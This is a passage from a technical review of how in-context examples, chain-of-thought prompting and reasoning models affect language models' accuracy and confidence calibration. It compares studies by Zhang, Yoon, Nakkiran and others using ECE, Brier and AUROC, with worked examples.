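# How In-Context Examples and Reasoning Prompts Affect the Accuracy and Calibration of Language Models

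## What accuracy, confidence and calibration mean for a prompted model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes an answer one token at a time. A user can change the answer without retraining the model by putting solved examples before the question or asking for written reasoning first. These prompts often raise accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. They also change its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Anyone who has to decide which answers to check by hand needs good calibration, and researchers disagree about whether examples and reasoning improve or damage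 it.

### Examples, reasoning prompts and reasoning models

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used the name in-context learning for adapting a model to a task through instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. They tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, with no solved examples (zero-shot), with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA its accuracy went from 64.3% to 68.0% to 71.2%. Later papers speak of a k-shot prompt, one that contains k solved examples before the question. If x stands for a question and y for its answer, the prompt is the sequence

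$$[x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x]$$

and the model has to supply the missing y.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting puts an explanation $e$ between each example question and its answer, which turns the sequence into $[x_1, e_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, e_k, y_k, x]$. The model then writes an explanation before it answers. According to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and colleagues had earlier tried intermediate computations under the name "scratchpads", mostly for tasks involving programs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that eight worked solutions in the prompt produced large gains on mathematical word problems. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with "Let's think step by step" and used a second prompt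 to extract the final answer.

A question from Wei and colleagues shows the difference. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, so it has 9 left. The table's last column gives the accuracy Kojima and colleagues measured for each format on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. Their few-shot prompts contained eight examples.

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the model writes | GSM8K accuracy |
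|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The apple question | A number | 10.4% |
| Few-shot | Other questions with bare answers, then the apple question | A number (27 in Wei and colleagues' illustration, which is wrong) | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot CoT | The apple question and a request for steps | Some working, then a number | 40.7% |
| Few-shot CoT | Other questions with their working and answers, then the apple question | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, so 9 | 48.7% |
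| Reasoning model | The apple question | A long chain that may redo the sum or try another reading, then 9 | not tested |

Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out reasoning steps improves accuracy. Accuracy stayed about the same as without reasoning when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, or when it wrote the steps after the answer. The steps evidently help because they are already in the text when the model produces its answer. The probability the model assigns to that answer, and so its confidence, also depends on those steps.

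A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought by default. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced one such model, o1, which is now deprecated, and noted that the best models already scored too high on GSM8K for the test to distinguish them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained their first version, R1-Zero, by sampling 16 outputs per question and rewarding correct final answers in the required format. During training, the chains grew longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not depend on the model's confidence. The same team found that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the performance of the finished R1, so the benefits of examples and reasoning do not necessarily add up.

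Besides being long, these chains show slow thinking, the usual name for reasoning that explores alternatives, checks itself and backtracks instead of following a straight line of steps. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, print a chain about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It starts with Solon, rules him out because his council had 400 members, arrives at Cleisthenes, and then considers Pericles and rules him out as too late.

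Later comparisons also involve base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and please users.

### Three ways to read confidence off an answer

Suppose a model answers 9 to the apple question. Researchers have at least three ways of putting a number on its confidence, and the numbers need not agree. (The values below are invented for illustration.)

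Answer-token probability comes from the model's output layer. After the words "The answer is", the model might give the token "9" a probability of 0.72, "27" a probability of 0.15, and spread the rest over other tokens. Its confidence is 0.72. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measures confidence this way, taking the largest probability among the possible answers. A label such as "Positive" may be a single token or be split into "Pos" and "itive", so *Calibrate to Discriminate* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds the probabilities of "Positive" and "Pos".

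Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports in words or numbers when a prompt asks for it. Many papers call it "verbalized confidence". Yoon and colleagues instruct the model to solve the question, assess its confidence in the answer, and pick one of ten classes, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). They count the class "Highly likely" (0.8 to 0.9) as a confidence of about 0.85. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) instead ask for a number between 0 and 1. For multiple-choice questions, they ask for a number for every option and rescale the numbers if they don't sum to 1.

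Agreement confidence measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample 50 responses per question, group them by meaning so that "9" and "There are 9 apples" count as the same answer, and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 40 of the 50 responses give 9, confidence is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.06. The researchers then mark only the most common answer right or wrong, and it can be right even when many individual responses are wrong.

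With CoT prompting the first and last of these signals can come apart for a simple reason. The answer-token probability is $P(y \mid x, e)$, the probability of the answer given the question and the one explanation the model happened to write. Agreement confidence estimates the probability of the answer over all the explanations it could have written:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_e P(e \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, e)$$

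Once a chain has reached "3 + 6 =", almost any competent model will give 9 a probability near 1. After a chain that went wrong earlier, the model can give 27 an equally high probability. If a fifth of the chains go wrong, the answer-token probability may be 0.99 for every chain, while agreement confidence is 0.8.

Practical limits also affect the choice of confidence measure. Companies that sell access to a model often hide its token probabilities, and sampling 50 responses costs 50 times as much as sampling one. Stated confidence works with any model and needs only a few extra tokens, which helps explain its popularity, but it may not correspond to any of the model's internal probabilities.

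### Scoring confidence

Scoring a model's confidence requires marking each answer right or wrong, and that mark depends partly on the grading procedure. Kojima and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 12.7% with one wording of the phrase that elicits the final answer and 54.3% with another. An apparent gain in accuracy can therefore come partly from more readable formatting, which also affects any measure that compares confidence with accuracy.

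Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer i, and let $y_i$ from here on be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The commonest measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the n answers into M bins by confidence, compares accuracy with average confidence inside each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_m$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

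The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is the power to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

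$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Take 100 answers. The model gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 of those right, which is 75%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 26 right, or 65%. Then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.65 - 0.6| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11$$

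$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{45(0.1)^2 + 15(0.9)^2 + 26(0.4)^2 + 14(0.6)^2}{100} = 0.218$$

AUROC compares each of the 71 right answers with each of the 29 wrong ones, which makes 2,059 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 14 = 630 pairs, and 45 × 15 + 26 × 14 = 1,039 pairs are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (630 + 519.5) / 2,059, or about 0.56. This model is moderately miscalibrated, and its confidence is of very little use for telling which answers are wrong.

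ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable because researchers choose their own bins. Zhang and colleagues use ten bins, Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers stated with complete certainty, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant called SmoothECE.

### Two limits on calibration error

ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore also report overconfidence, which they define as average confidence minus accuracy. A negative value means underconfidence. In the example, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.71, so overconfidence is 0.07.

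The two measures fit together exactly. Let O be the part of ECE that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy (0.09 in the example) and U the part from bins where it falls short (0.02). Then ECE is O + U, while average confidence minus accuracy is O − U. Since neither part can be negative,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = O + U \;\ge\; |O - U| = \bigl|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr|$$

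ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it equals that gap when all the bins err in the same direction. Across six question sets and 11 models, Michael and colleagues report an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, so the ECE of the pooled answers must be at least 0.09. It could well be higher, because the models were overconfident on law-school logic problems and underconfident on science trivia, and errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

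There is also a ceiling, and it applies only to overconfidence. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so in any bin the excess of confidence over accuracy is at most $1 - \mathrm{acc}_m$. Summing over the bins gives

$$O \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,(1 - \mathrm{acc}_m) = 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

A model that always claims certainty reaches this ceiling exactly. Nakkiran and colleagues draw the same limit on their plots of calibration error against accuracy, as the line for a predictor that puts all its probability on one answer. If such a model goes from 60% to 90% accuracy, its ECE falls from 0.4 to 0.1, although its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A drop in ECE that comes with a rise in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the model's confidence has become a better guide to which answers are right.

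### Why low calibration error is not enough

Another model might get the same 71 answers right but give all 100 answers a confidence of 0.71. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. A user with time to check 40 answers would have to pick them at random and would catch 11.6 of the 29 errors on average. With the model in the worked example, the user could check the 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and catch 14 errors, which is better but still poor.

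The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so Yoon and colleagues report it beside ECE and AUROC. It can still favour the wrong model for a given purpose. The constant model scores 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206, better than the example model's 0.218, even though only the example model can flag errors. The example model scores worse because its penalty of 0.0145 for miscalibration (the squared gap in each bin, weighted by size) exceeds its credit of 0.0024 for discrimination (the squared distance of each bin's accuracy from 0.71, weighted likewise).

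Real models can behave much like the constant model. Cheng and colleagues simulate two models with equal accuracy and equal ECE. Accuracy rises with confidence in the first but is the same at every confidence level in the second. They report that Llama chat models, given zero-shot and few-shot prompts on five text-classification tasks, look much like the second, a pattern they call indiscriminate miscalibration. To detect it, they use an existing score called MacroCE, which averages the distance between confidence and outcome separately over right and wrong answers and then takes the mean of the two. This equals (1 − d)/2, where d is the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones. Every constant model therefore gets 0.5, whatever its ECE, and the worked example gets 0.48.

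Reliable confidence therefore needs both calibration and discrimination, and a prompt may improve one while harming the other. For example, a model could state 0.95 on all its right answers and 0.85 on all its wrong ones. With 71% accuracy, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE would be a poor 0.28. This case is the easier one to repair because the ranking is already correct and only the confidence scores need to change. Recalibration corrects such scores afterwards, using a function fitted on labelled data.

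### Another meaning of "calibration"

Many papers on in-context learning use "calibration" to mean correcting the bias that few-shot prompts create towards certain labels, regardless of the input. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues, the model may favour the label that most of the examples carry, the label of the last examples, or a word that is common in ordinary text. To improve accuracy, Zhao and colleagues estimate this bias and adjust for it, which can change the predicted label. Zhang and colleagues point out that several later papers also use the word in this sense, whereas their own subject is uncertainty. A paper can thus call a few-shot classifier "calibrated" without testing whether answers at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. From here on, calibration means the match between confidence and the frequency of being right.

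### Three views of the effect

Researchers hold three main views on how examples and reasoning affect calibration. Zhang and colleagues, who use answer-token probabilities, see a trade-off in which the first few examples and chain-of-thought prompts raise both accuracy and calibration error. Yoon and colleagues, who use the confidence a model states, argue that slow thinking makes that confidence more accurate, even on questions where it does not improve the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues, who measure agreement among answers, argue that base models become calibrated during their original training on text, and that chain-of-thought reasoning can break this calibration because the model can no longer predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will reach.

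## The case that examples and reasoning prompts trade calibration for accuracy

The main evidence for a trade-off between calibration and accuracy comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They found that calibration partly recovers once the prompt holds about eight examples. Later work on newer models supports some of these findings. However, the figures from Zhang and colleagues support a narrower claim, because most of the loss of calibration comes with the first example and some of it is underconfidence.

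### How accuracy and calibration error moved together

Zhang and colleagues gave the models prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 8 solved examples. They drew the examples at random from each task's training set, ran every experiment ten times and averaged the results. They used the answer-token probability as the measure of confidence. Four of the eight tasks need only a label. In the other four, the examples contained written explanations, which led the model to write its own before answering. The table shows the results for LLaMA-30B.

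| Task | Explanations in the examples | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 8 examples | ECE with 0, 1 and 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (topic of a news item) | No | 0.370, 0.830, 0.855 | 0.261, 0.043, 0.047 |
| RTE (does a text imply a statement?) | No | 0.672, 0.742, 0.752 | 0.023, 0.051, 0.058 |
| CB (the same, with a third label, "neither") | No | 0.500, 0.696, 0.796 | 0.069, 0.312, 0.181 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | No | 0.607, 0.930, 0.964 | 0.083, 0.163, 0.080 |
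| Strategy QA (yes-or-no questions) | Yes | 0.450, 0.619, 0.665 | 0.204, 0.154, 0.152 |
| Commonsense QA (five options) | Yes | 0.356, 0.589, 0.653 | 0.048, 0.232, 0.289 |
| OpenBook QA (school science) | Yes | 0.386, 0.561, 0.662 | 0.036, 0.231, 0.191 |
| World Tree (school science) | Yes | 0.534, 0.570, 0.646* | 0.112, 0.211, 0.206* |

*With four examples, because eight made the prompt too long.

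The strongest evidence for the trade-off comes from Commonsense QA, where going from no examples to eight raised accuracy from 0.356 to 0.653 but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) sixfold, from 0.048 to 0.289. On SST-2, ECE doubled to 0.163 with one example but fell back to 0.080 with eight, by which time accuracy had risen from 0.607 to 0.964.

Across the eight tasks, most of the harm to calibration came from adding the first example. It raised accuracy on all eight, but it also raised ECE on six, lowering it only on AGNews and Strategy QA. From one example to eight, accuracy kept rising on every task, while ECE fell on CB, SST-2 and OpenBook QA, rose on Commonsense QA, and changed by less than 0.01 on the other four.

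The comparison with no examples also makes the first example look more harmful to calibration than it is. Without examples, LLaMA-7B classified 48.3% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, slightly below chance, yet its ECE was only 0.038. A model that gives each of two labels a probability near 0.5 and then guesses will always have a low ECE. Once an example shows the model how to do the task, its confidence can move away from 0.5 and differ more from its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was much less accurate without examples, even though it was well calibrated.

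SST-2 results from models that could already do the task without examples support this reading. The accuracy of Vicuna-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations, rose from 0.893 with no examples to 0.968 with eight, while its ECE fell from 0.041 to 0.021. Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned on instructions, improved from 0.730 to 0.952, and its ECE fell from 0.139 to 0.026. On AGNews, however, both models became more accurate but less well calibrated between zero and eight examples, so starting with a capable model doesn't always prevent the trade-off.

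Some of these numbers are unreliable. On CB, LLaMA-30B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.304 across the ten runs with one example, against 0.068 with three, so accuracy with a single example depends heavily on which example is used. The appendix also contradicts some of the main results. For LLaMA-30B on SST-2, it gives an ECE of 0.339 at one example and 0.287 at eight, while the main table gives 0.163 and 0.080. If the appendix is right, calibration hardly recovered. Results from the smaller models do suggest a recovery, with ECE on SST-2 falling from 0.142 at one example to 0.064 at eight for LLaMA-7B, and from 0.134 to 0.053 for LLaMA-13B.

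### Underconfidence on SST-2, overconfidence on reasoning tasks

It is tempting to read a rise in ECE as growing overconfidence, but on SST-2 most of the error was underconfidence. With one example, LLaMA-30B's accuracy was 0.930. The overconfident part of ECE can't exceed 1 − accuracy, so overconfidence explains at most 0.07 of the 0.163. The underconfident part U must supply the rest:

$$U \;\ge\; 0.163 - (1 - 0.930) = 0.093$$

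The model was right on 93% of the reviews, and its average confidence was at most 0.907. Underconfidence accounts for at least 57% of its calibration error (ECE). Zhang and colleagues do not calculate this share, but it follows from their averages and the ceiling derived earlier. Underconfidence is also more than half of ECE with two, three, four and eight examples. The contradiction in the appendix does not weaken the case for underconfidence, because an ECE of 0.339 at the same accuracy would mean even more of it.

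CB probably follows the same pattern. In a separate table, Zhang and colleagues list LLaMA-30B's average answer-token probability on CB as 0.566 with one example and 0.629 with four, when accuracy was 0.696 and 0.814. These averages may exaggerate the underconfidence, because some of the probability must have gone to words other than the three labels. The average without examples is 0.193, but if the three label probabilities summed to 1, the largest would be at least 0.333.

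Underconfidence is less harmful to users than overconfidence. Someone who checks by hand every answer with confidence below 0.9 would waste time on SST-2 reviews that an underconfident model had classified correctly, but would miss errors that an overconfident model had scored above 0.9.

With four examples, Zhang and colleagues found the models consistently overconfident on all four reasoning tasks, which is the more dangerous kind of miscalibration. On Commonsense QA and OpenBook QA, nearly all of LLaMA-30B's answers had a confidence above 0.8, although about 35% of them were wrong. The researchers also drew 100 reasoning questions at random, counted the wrong answers above various confidence thresholds, and found that on Commonsense QA the number of confident errors rose as they added examples to the prompt.

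One such error came from a question about what a curious person who is blind and paralysed would do. The correct option was "analyse". LLaMA-30B wrote that such a person cannot see a favourite show, cannot hear the news "as you are blind", and cannot examine things, but can "go somewhere to see things". It then chose "go somewhere" with a probability of 0.972. Zhang and colleagues manually checked the explanations on Commonsense QA and found that wrong explanations tended to accompany wrong answers. A person could therefore catch some of these errors by reading the reasoning, even when the model assigns its answer a high probability.

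Another of the model errors printed in the paper may be a mistake in the answer key. When asked whether the voice of the Genie in Disney's *Aladdin* is still alive, LLaMA-30B wrote that Robin Williams was the voice and died in 2014, and answered "False" with a probability of 0.847. The paper lists "True" as the correct answer. Such mistakes make a model look more overconfident than it is.

### No matched test of written reasoning

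Zhang and colleagues say that calibration "significantly degrades" after the model generates a long explanation. Isolating that effect would require testing the same model on the same questions with the same number of examples, once with explanations and once without. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes this comparison. The appendix adds results for smaller LLaMA models on all eight tasks and for five other models on the label-only tasks, but it has no results for a reasoning task with examples that give only the answers.

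The experiment instead offers two comparisons that each change more than one thing. Moving from zero examples to one on Commonsense QA adds both an example and a written explanation, and the example alone could have raised ECE, as it did on SST-2. Comparing the reasoning tasks with the label-only tasks changes the questions as well. This difference matters, because CB's examples contain no explanations, yet its ECE of 0.312 with one example is higher than any of LLaMA-30B's figures on the reasoning tasks.

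The claim is still plausible. As the apple question illustrated, the answer-token probability can be near 1 even after a faulty chain, and the high confidence on Commonsense QA fits that pattern. But this evidence doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether bare answers would have done better on the same questions.

### Why the first examples might disturb calibration

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a single example may not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. From one labelled film review, a model can learn which answers the user expects, but little about where the line between positive and negative falls. They also suggest that calibration does not always improve with more examples because transformers, the type of network behind these models, have difficulty using information from far back in a long text. They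 tested neither explanation directly.

In their measurements, the first example does change the model far more than later ones. On AGNews, LLaMA-30B's average answer probability rose from 0.214 without examples to 0.821 with one, then was 0.819 with four and 0.865 with eight. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, fell from 3.92 to 0.65 and then to 0.44. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model behaves fairly similarly once the prompt has specified the task. Accuracy and ECE also changed most with the first example.

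They then tested whether the content of extra examples matters or only the length of the prompt. On SST-2 they gave LLaMA-7B either new examples, one labelled example several times over, or one review repeated with its label given only once.| What the prompt contains | Accuracy with 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples | ECE with 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Different labelled examples | 0.740, 0.877, 0.917, 0.954 | 0.098, 0.132, 0.108, 0.064 |
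| One labelled example, repeated | 0.740, 0.693, 0.801, 0.820 | 0.098, 0.155, 0.117, 0.111 |
| One review repeated, one label | 0.740, 0.668, 0.657, 0.607 | 0.098, 0.208, 0.220, 0.219 |

Only new examples brought ECE below its starting value. Repeating the labelled example raised accuracy somewhat but made calibration slightly worse than with one copy, and repeating the bare review made both worse. The recovery at eight examples therefore depends on what the model learns from them, not on prompt length alone. This experiment tested one small model on one easy task, but a later experiment with newer models had a similar result.

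That experiment is from *Uncertainty Unveiled* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which gave Llama-3.1-8B either a growing set of different examples or the same 4 or 10 examples repeated. The tasks were AGNews and logic puzzles about the order of five objects. Only the different examples lowered the model's uncertainty.

Label bias may also raise calibration error in prompts with few examples, because it distorts the probabilities of the labels. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025), which uses "calibration" to mean correcting such bias, describes an anti-recency effect, in which models lean away from the labels of recent examples. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the effect faded as the number of examples grew from 3 to 20. The experiment measured the bias but not ECE.

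### Fine-tuning with few labels is no escape

A user with a small set of labelled examples could fine-tune the model on them, which changes its weights, instead of putting them in the prompt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, compared the two approaches and their combination. When labelled data were scarce, they found miscalibration with every method, not just in-context learning. This suggests that Zhang and colleagues' finding is more an example of a wider problem with learning from very few labels than a peculiarity of prompts.

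Li and colleagues' comparison favoured fine-tuning, which had at least 16 times as much labelled data as prompting. They put three examples in the prompt of Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model from Google, but fine-tuned it on 50 labelled examples for most datasets and 800 for one called Manifestos. Fine-tuning still did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues advise choosing between the methods according to whether the model has already seen the dataset in training, and they report better calibration from combining predictions made with different prompts or examples.

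Some of their calibration figures can't be right, though. On the tasks with two labels, SST-2 and RTE, they include values such as an ECE of 0.915 at 95% accuracy. If the two label probabilities sum to 1, the model's confidence is never below 0.5. Each right answer can then add at most 0.5 to the total error and each wrong one at most 1, before averaging, which gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\le\; 0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.525$$

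The case for miscalibration across all methods therefore has to rest on their other five datasets.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Newer models accept much longer prompts, so researchers can test whether the recovery that began at eight examples continues. Zhang and colleagues noted that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had found calibration error falling steadily as examples were added. Wang and colleagues used up to 256 examples and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the label probabilities pooled from six random sets of examples.

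Accuracy and confidence generally rose together. When the number of AGNews examples increased from 2 to 256, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.5% and its average entropy fell from 0.148 to 0.065. Harder problems needed many more examples to show much benefit. On logic puzzles, the first examples barely changed the entropy of the smaller models, and large gains in accuracy came only with several hundred examples. The effect also varied by model. Going from 4 to 128 examples raised uncertainty on 16.6% of Commonsense QA questions for Llama-3.1-8B, but on 72.6% for Qwen1.5-7B.

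Wang and colleagues do not report ECE, but their entropies allow a rough check. If a model gives its top label a probability of 1 − e, the entropy (in natural logarithms) is at least 2 ln 2 × e, or about 1.39e. An average entropy of 0.065 therefore puts average confidence at no less than

$$1 - \frac{0.065}{1.39} \approx 0.953$$

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's accuracy with 256 examples was 0.905, so it was overconfident by at least 0.048. With two examples, it was overconfident by at least 0.017. Because these are lower bounds, they do not prove that overconfidence grew with more examples. They also assume that the accuracy refers to the same pooled predictions. Part of the overconfidence may come from the experiment's sampling temperature of 0.7, which concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Still, hundreds of examples evidently did not make this model's confidence match its accuracy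 on an easy task.

The added examples may have made the confidence more useful in another way. Wang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well low entropy picks out right answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.686 with one AGNews example to 0.837 with 128, and from 0.563 to 0.798 on Commonsense QA. ECE would not have shown these large gains in discrimination. But on Commonsense QA, AUROC for Mistral-7B fell from 0.739 to 0.728, and for Qwen1.5-7B it barely changed from start to finish.

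With more examples, it can also matter less which ones the user picks. Wang and colleagues split total entropy into the average entropy within each of six sets of examples and the remainder, which reflects disagreement between the sets. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AGNews, the disagreement rose from 0.069 with two examples to 0.091 with eight, then fell to 0.030 with 128. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that a handful of examples leaves uncertainty that comes from the data. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the overall fall in uncertainty to the entropy within sets, and they interpret this part as the model gaining knowledge of the task. But in their figures for the same model on the five-object puzzles, disagreement between the sets accounts for most of the fall, 0.112 of 0.151.

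Current models are not always miscalibrated after a few examples either. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) presents a method for correcting the probabilities of models that classify from examples, and describes one of its test models, Qwen-3.5-9B, as reasonably well calibrated without it. This work is less useful for updating the strongest part of Zhang and colleagues' case, the overconfidence on reasoning tasks, because Wang and colleagues left out chain-of-thought prompts. They judged that existing methods could not follow uncertainty through several steps of reasoning.

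## The case that slow reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate

Yoon and colleagues studied models that reason before they answer and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Zhang and colleagues. Their comparison of slow thinking with straight-line reasoning is broad and mostly holds up. Their evidence on why slow thinking helps is weaker, especially the experiment closest to in-context learning, which lacks an important control.

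### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA ask for facts, and the other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. Every model received the same prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and one of the ten confidence classes. Because the ordinary models also wrote a chain of thought, the study compares slow thinking with straight-line reasoning.

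In 33 of the 36 pairings of reasoning model and dataset, the reasoning model did better than its counterpart on every calibration measure the researchers counted. For the multiple-choice tests, they counted only the Brier score and AUROC. Their appendix also gives ECE, and including it lowers the count to 32, because one reasoning model had an ECE of 0.105 on MMLU-Pro mathematics, worse than its counterpart's 0.094.

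The trivia questions serve as a control. Written reasoning does little to help a model recall a fact, so both models in a pair should have similar accuracy, and a difference in accuracy can't easily explain a difference in calibration. The best-matched pair is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen2.5 model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On TriviaQA, their accuracy was 0.718 and 0.727, but their ECE was 0.129 and 0.042. If both models were overconfident in every bin, the difference in accuracy would account for only 0.009 of the difference in ECE, and the other 0.078 would come from a difference in stated confidence. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence classes. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, and above 60% its confidence closely matched its accuracy.

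On five resampled sets of TriviaQA questions, the gap in average ECE was smaller (0.100 against 0.051), but it still far exceeded the variation between sets. AUROC barely differed (0.774 against 0.789, with standard deviations of about 0.02). For this pair, slow thinking improved calibration much more clearly than discrimination.

In the May 2025 preprint's tables, all 24 results for the reasoning model QwQ are identical to those for Qwen3 in its thinking mode. One set is probably a copying error, so the tables cover at most five reasoning models. This affects an important comparison, between Qwen3 with slow thinking on and off, because both modes use the same weights. The comparison can also be made from a second run of Qwen3, in which the ten classes were described only in words. In that run, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.079 with thinking and 0.169 without.

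The benefit also depends on how the prompt asks for confidence. In another variant, the models stated a probability such as 0.95 directly. The table shows NonambigQA results for both formats, with the ordinary model first in each cell and the reasoning model second.

| Pair | ECE, ten classes | ECE, direct number | AUROC, ten classes | AUROC, direct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.374, 0.380 | 0.720, 0.749 | 0.672, 0.770 |
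| GLM-4, GLM-Z1 | 0.246, 0.209 | 0.217, 0.306 | 0.643, 0.721 | 0.702, 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5, EXAONE-Deep | 0.302, 0.288 | 0.357, 0.330 | 0.721, 0.743 | 0.647, 0.796 |
| Qwen3 without and with thinking | 0.403, 0.226* | 0.379, 0.380 | 0.572, 0.757* | 0.659, 0.725 |

*The figures for thinking mode are among the duplicated results.

When models stated their confidence directly as numbers, three of the four reasoning models had a higher ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts on NonambigQA, but all four had a higher AUROC. On TriviaQA, the reasoning model had the lower ECE in every pair, though R1-Distill-Qwen's advantage shrank, with an ECE of 0.184 against its counterpart's 0.195. The improvement in discrimination depends less on the response format than the improvement in ECE does.

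The three exceptions among the 36 pairings are all in AUROC. GLM-4 beat GLM-Z1 on both mathematics subsets, and EXAONE-3.5 beat EXAONE-Deep on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. Yoon and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tends to state 95% confidence when its answer is among the options and 85% when it has to choose the nearest one. They call the resulting advantage unearned, partly because the model uses only two confidence levels.

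The first half of that explanation is reasonable, since open questions offer no such cue, but the second half is not. As long as accuracy rises with confidence, merging several confidence levels into two can only lower AUROC, because it turns more correctly ordered pairs than wrongly ordered ones into ties. The cue would also help someone decide which multiple-choice answers to check, wherever it came from.

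Reasoning models still rarely express serious doubt. R1-Distill-Qwen seldom stated a confidence below 55%, which hurts calibration most on hard questions. On NonambigQA it got 49.1% right, and its ECE was 0.195, more than four times its TriviaQA figure. Its accuracy was 0.236 lower than on TriviaQA, but its average confidence was at most 0.083 lower, at 0.686, if it was overconfident in every NonambigQA bin. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that reasoning models also answer "I don't know" less often on factual questions.

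### Confidence at each tenth of the chain

If slow thinking improves stated confidence, the improvement should grow as the model writes. Yoon and colleagues cut each chain of thought at every 10% of its tokens, from 0% to 100%, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its answer and confidence. In one chain, about the council of 500, the answer was Cleisthenes at every cut. Confidence rose when the model wrote that he had created the council, fell when it brought up Pericles as a possible answer, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

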